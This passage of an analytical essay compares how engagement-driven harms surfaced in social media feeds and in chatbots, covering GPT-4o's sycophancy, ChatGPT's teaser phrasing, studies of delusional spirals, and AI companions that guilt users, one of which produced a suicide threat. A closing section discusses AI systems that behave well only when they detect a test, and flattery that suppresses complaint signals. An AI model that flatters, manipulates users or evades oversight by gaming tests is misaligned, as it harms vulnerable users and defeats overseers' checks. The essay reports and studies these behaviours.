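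Users in the test had liked the flattery, so individual approval couldn't have exposed it. People may have had to see each other's conversations to realise that the praise was indiscriminate. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The company also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good, which is the opposite of Stepanov's rule about MSI.

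Details of the launch decision came out more slowly. In November 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarized a New York Times investigation, which reported that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success. The version labelled "HH" did well in A/B tests because users came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI's account from May says that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and outsiders had to wait seven months to learn of the conflict.

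Restoring the old model didn't solve the whole problem either, because the March version was also sycophantic. Since that month, Altman had been getting emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before, and in some of those conversations it had validated delusions. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 but gave it back to paying subscribers when users protested. The absurd version had lasted a few days, but this milder one, which many people loved, lasted more than nine months longer. OpenAI withdrew it on 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. By then a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits involving users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. Another user told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of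 suicide.

### Engagement-seeking in chatbots since then

In March 2026, users noticed that ChatGPT had begun ending its answers with teasers that offered a surprising extra fact if they asked for it. TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* reports that OpenAI released an update mid-month to reduce this "teaser-style phrasing."

An outsider investigated where the teasers came from. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* describes sending OpenAI's models the question "How can I rake my yard?", which had often produced a teaser on the ChatGPT website. Without a system prompt, none of 450 responses contained one, and neither did any of 864 responses to more varied questions across eight models from three companies. The teasers were still on the website on 16 March and had gone by the 17th. Because they seemed to appear and disappear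 in several models at once, the post suggests that OpenAI had changed the system prompt, and that the models hadn't learned to write teasers in training.

This is indirect evidence, since only OpenAI could see the system prompt, and the post acknowledges that training might have made the habit easy to trigger. But with no teasers in 450 tries, the true rate without a system prompt is probably below 0.7%. One person, in a short time, got further towards the cause than auditors of social media feeds usually do, because outsiders can't run a feed with some of its instructions removed.

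Chatbots also leave users with a much better record than feeds do, since a chat log contains everything the user and the chatbot wrote. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They had a language model label each of the 391,562 messages for 28 kinds of behaviour and checked a sample by hand. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Conversations went on much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship.

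That pattern is consistent with affection keeping people talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also invite more affection. The participants were unusual by design, so the 80% can't be generalized to ordinary conversations. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) has a similar limitation. It draws on interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions coaxed users into further conversation and asked them for care, and one produced a suicide threat when its user suggested breaking up. The excerpts show that commercial products generate such messages, but not that a company trained for them, since a model could also have learned them from fiction about bad relationships.

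Researchers can at least test for such behaviour directly. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives an AI evaluator a list of "engagement hooks" to look for, such as making users feel guilty for having been away. The list is broad enough to include "Try it and let me know!", so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is manipulative. Tests can also confirm that models have improved. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds. Outsiders also found progress in later models. The nonprofit Transluce, for example, judged GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions, whereas nobody outside Meta could make an equivalent check on Instagram.

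Some of these advantages may not last. *AI Watchdog* (2026) points out that a chatbot can generate manipulative messages on the spot and tailor them to the user, which makes them harder to recognize than a misleading button that everyone sees. As chatbots remember more about each person, different users' screenshots will become harder to compare, as their feeds already are. Slow harms are as hard to see in a chat log as in a feed. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) cites experiments in which prolonged exposure to sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with their real social interactions, an effect that no single message would reveal.

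Evidence about OpenAI's decisions is starting to come from courts, as it did with Meta. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* describes a June 2026 complaint alleging that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o's original launch into one week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. These are one side's allegations, but discovery could produce documents to test them.

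### Systems that could hide what they do

A recommender doesn't plan to conceal anything. As far as anyone knows, TikTok's feed treats a sock puppet account like any other user unless the company has programmed it otherwise, which is why audits work. They would fail on a system that behaved well only when it detected a test. Volkswagen's engineers built a crude version of this into diesel cars, with software that recognized an emissions test and cut emissions only during the test.

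The second half of Christiano's essay concerns AI systems that might learn to do this without anyone's help. If training produces a system that seeks influence and understands its situation, the system can gain more influence by appearing helpful and harmless. Testing for good behaviour and rewarding whatever passes could then favour systems that are good at passing. Christiano argues that detection depends on the testers knowing something the system doesn't, and he says he doesn't know how often such systems would arise. The history of feeds provides no evidence about this, because feeds have never been capable of it.

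Optimization can also weaken detection without any plan to do so. GPT-4o's thumbs-down button was partly a way for users to report faults. Once OpenAI trained the model on those ratings, the model could get fewer thumbs-down by giving better responses or by flattering users so that they didn't mind bad ones. A feed that ranks by predicted survey answers has the same weakness. As a company trains more on users' complaints, a lack of complaints becomes weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

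The comparison also rests on a small sample. It covers one industry, all four rows of the table come from one company, and two of them depend on a single employee. Facebook did a lot of research on its users, let thousands of staff read the results, and operates in a country where plaintiffs can demand internal documents. A company that studied its users less, or restricted access to the results, might have the same problems and not appear in the table.
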